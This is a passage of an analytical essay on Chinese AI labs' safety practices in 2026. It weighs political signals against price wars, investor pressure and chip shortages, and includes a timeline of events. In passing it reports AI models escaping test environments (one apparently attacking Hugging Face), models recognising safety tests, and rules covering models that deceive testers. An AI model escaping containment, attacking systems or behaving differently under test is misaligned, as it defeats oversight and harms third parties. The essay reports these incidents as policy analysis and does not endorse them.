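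These freedoms matter most when a political demand conflicts with safety, and less in ordinary decisions, such as whether to spend a week's computing time on tests or training. An American lab can make that decision as badly as a Chinese one, and xAI's grades suggest that some do.

### August to December 2026

Chinese labs changed their behaviour a good deal in the second half of 2026, although the country's political system changed little. The build-up began in July, when officials started work on a state-led safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Days later Xi called for AI to stay under human control, and that month an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

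| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| August | News breaks that Kimi K3 got around a British test environment | Incident abroad |
| August | Concordia AI's monitoring shows risk indices up severalfold, partly on a new version of its tests | Capability gain |
| Mid-September | Amodei's call for a slowdown, which Beijing rejects | Foreign pressure |
| 14 September | TC260 publishes Framework 3.0, which covers models that deceive testers | Official signal |
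| Early October | SemiAnalysis's count of missing safety results reaches the press | Foreign criticism |
| October | ByteDance sets up its safety and alignment department | Lab measure |
| 16 October | Ministries propose export controls that cover some cyberattack technology | Official signal |
| 23 October | Moonshot releases K3.1 Pro, trained without cyberattack material but far better at hacking than its predecessor | Lab measure and capability gain |
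| November | Tencent has outsiders test Hy4 before launch, and Concordia AI publishes its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lab measures |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its release policy | Lab measure |
| Early December | MiniMax restricts some of M4's abilities | Lab measure and capability gain |

Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly disclosed new restrictions to curb misuse. Most of the labs' measures followed Framework 3.0, which seems to support the political explanation, but they also followed the incidents, the criticism and the jump in capabilities. A month or two is too short to tell which of these mattered.

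Some of the measures that came after an official signal may have started before it, because they take time to prepare. Moonshot must have chosen K3.1 Pro's training data well before the October launch, and DeepSeek probably began work on its 12-page policy before it had commissioned or received all the outside results.

More capable models could also have caused nearly everything in the table. Better agents escape test environments more often, which alarms regulators, foreign critics and the labs at the same time. Chow reported as early as June that Chinese models had become much better at recognising safety tests. If greater capability was the common cause, labs might have acted the same way without the new Framework.

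A clean test would need a signal that reached only some labs. Every lab could read Framework 3.0 on the same day, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

The official signals also pointed in different directions. Commentators in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* thought Xi's speech strongly favoured open source, and noticed that he grew livelier when he discussed it. DeepSeek and MiniMax then made their most capable models harder to get, so they were not simply following the preference he had shown most clearly. A state newspaper praised this restraint afterwards, but later praise is weak evidence that officials had asked for it.

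Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* reports that, according to the official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's opinion, developers have a greater duty of care the more autonomous their systems are. This also gives ByteDance a legal reason to keep agents within their permissions, even if no regulator checks.

A Chinese model as dangerous as Anthropic's Mythos would better test whether politics or competition explains the labs' behaviour. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible outcomes: a normal release with little interference, a limited release that starts with ministries and trusted companies, or no release outside labs and government. Competition favours a normal release. A limited release would fit either political control or genuine caution. MiniMax's plan to reserve some of M4's abilities for approved Chinese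 institutions already resembles a limited release.

### Prices, investors and computing power

A price war reduces both the money and the computing power available for safety. In May 2024 ByteDance priced its main Doubao model about 99% below the industry average. A rival that cut its price from the average to match would have needed to sell about 100 times as much usage to earn the same revenue. The extra usage would run on chips that could otherwise train or test models.

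Open weights make this worse, because other companies can host the same model and charge less. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* found that nearly every notable Chinese model that year was open, and that engineers and executives repeatedly cited DeepSeek's example as the reason. Rivalry and imitation seem to have spread open releases at least as much as official encouragement did.

Based on Zhipu's accounts, setting aside 2% of its research and development budget for safety would have cost about 43 million yuan in the first half of 2026. Delaying a new model by two weeks might cost less. Older models would keep selling, and if total sales fell by a fifth over those two weeks, the company would lose about 15 million yuan.

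The direct costs are therefore affordable, even for a company that loses money. The larger danger is that customers will switch to a rival's newer model and stay there, or that investors will take a delay as a sign of weakness. Zhipu and MiniMax must report their results to shareholders regularly, and Zhipu must also consider its planned Shanghai share sale. Their duty to disclose serious accidents gives both companies a modest incentive to prevent them, but revenue and losses appear in every report, unlike thorough safety testing.

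Scarce computing power does constrain Chinese labs, but it only partly excuses their behaviour. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, and that American controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing Chinese ones at scale. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that concentrating chips matters more than how many the country has in total. It estimated that China had enough chips to match a leading American training run of about 100,000 processors if it gathered them in one place.

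Testing a finished model normally takes far less computing power than training it. A lab with enough computing power to train a frontier model therefore has enough to run a basic set of dangerous-capability tests, even during a shortage. The shortage matters more for work that needs more computing power, such as long agent tests or training many experimental models to study deception. ByteDance promised its safety team computing power comparable to that of its model teams, but no leading Chinese lab has published what share of its computing power goes to safety work.

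### How much each explanation can carry

At most, competition and being behind the leaders could together explain nearly all of the one-point gap in the institute's overall grades. This estimate rests on three Chinese companies and three foreign ones, and political effects that raise some grades and lower others would not show up in the average.

Politics explains better than competition which safety work the labs do. Chinese labs do relatively well where regulators test them and badly where regulators don't, and they have tended to leave rules for frontier AI to the state. Competition for customers can explain some of this, because customers also notice when a model gives offensive answers, but it cannot explain why a lab prepares hundreds of questions about the Chinese political system.

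There is least evidence about money and computing power, where the two explanations differ most. If labs with plenty of chips and steady profits still spent almost nothing on frontier safety, competition would be a poor explanation. ByteDance comes closest to having those resources and has just created the best-resourced safety team publicly known at a Chinese company, which slightly favours the competition explanation. Its safety spending over the next year, especially during a content campaign or a hurried launch, would be far better evidence than its announcement of the team.
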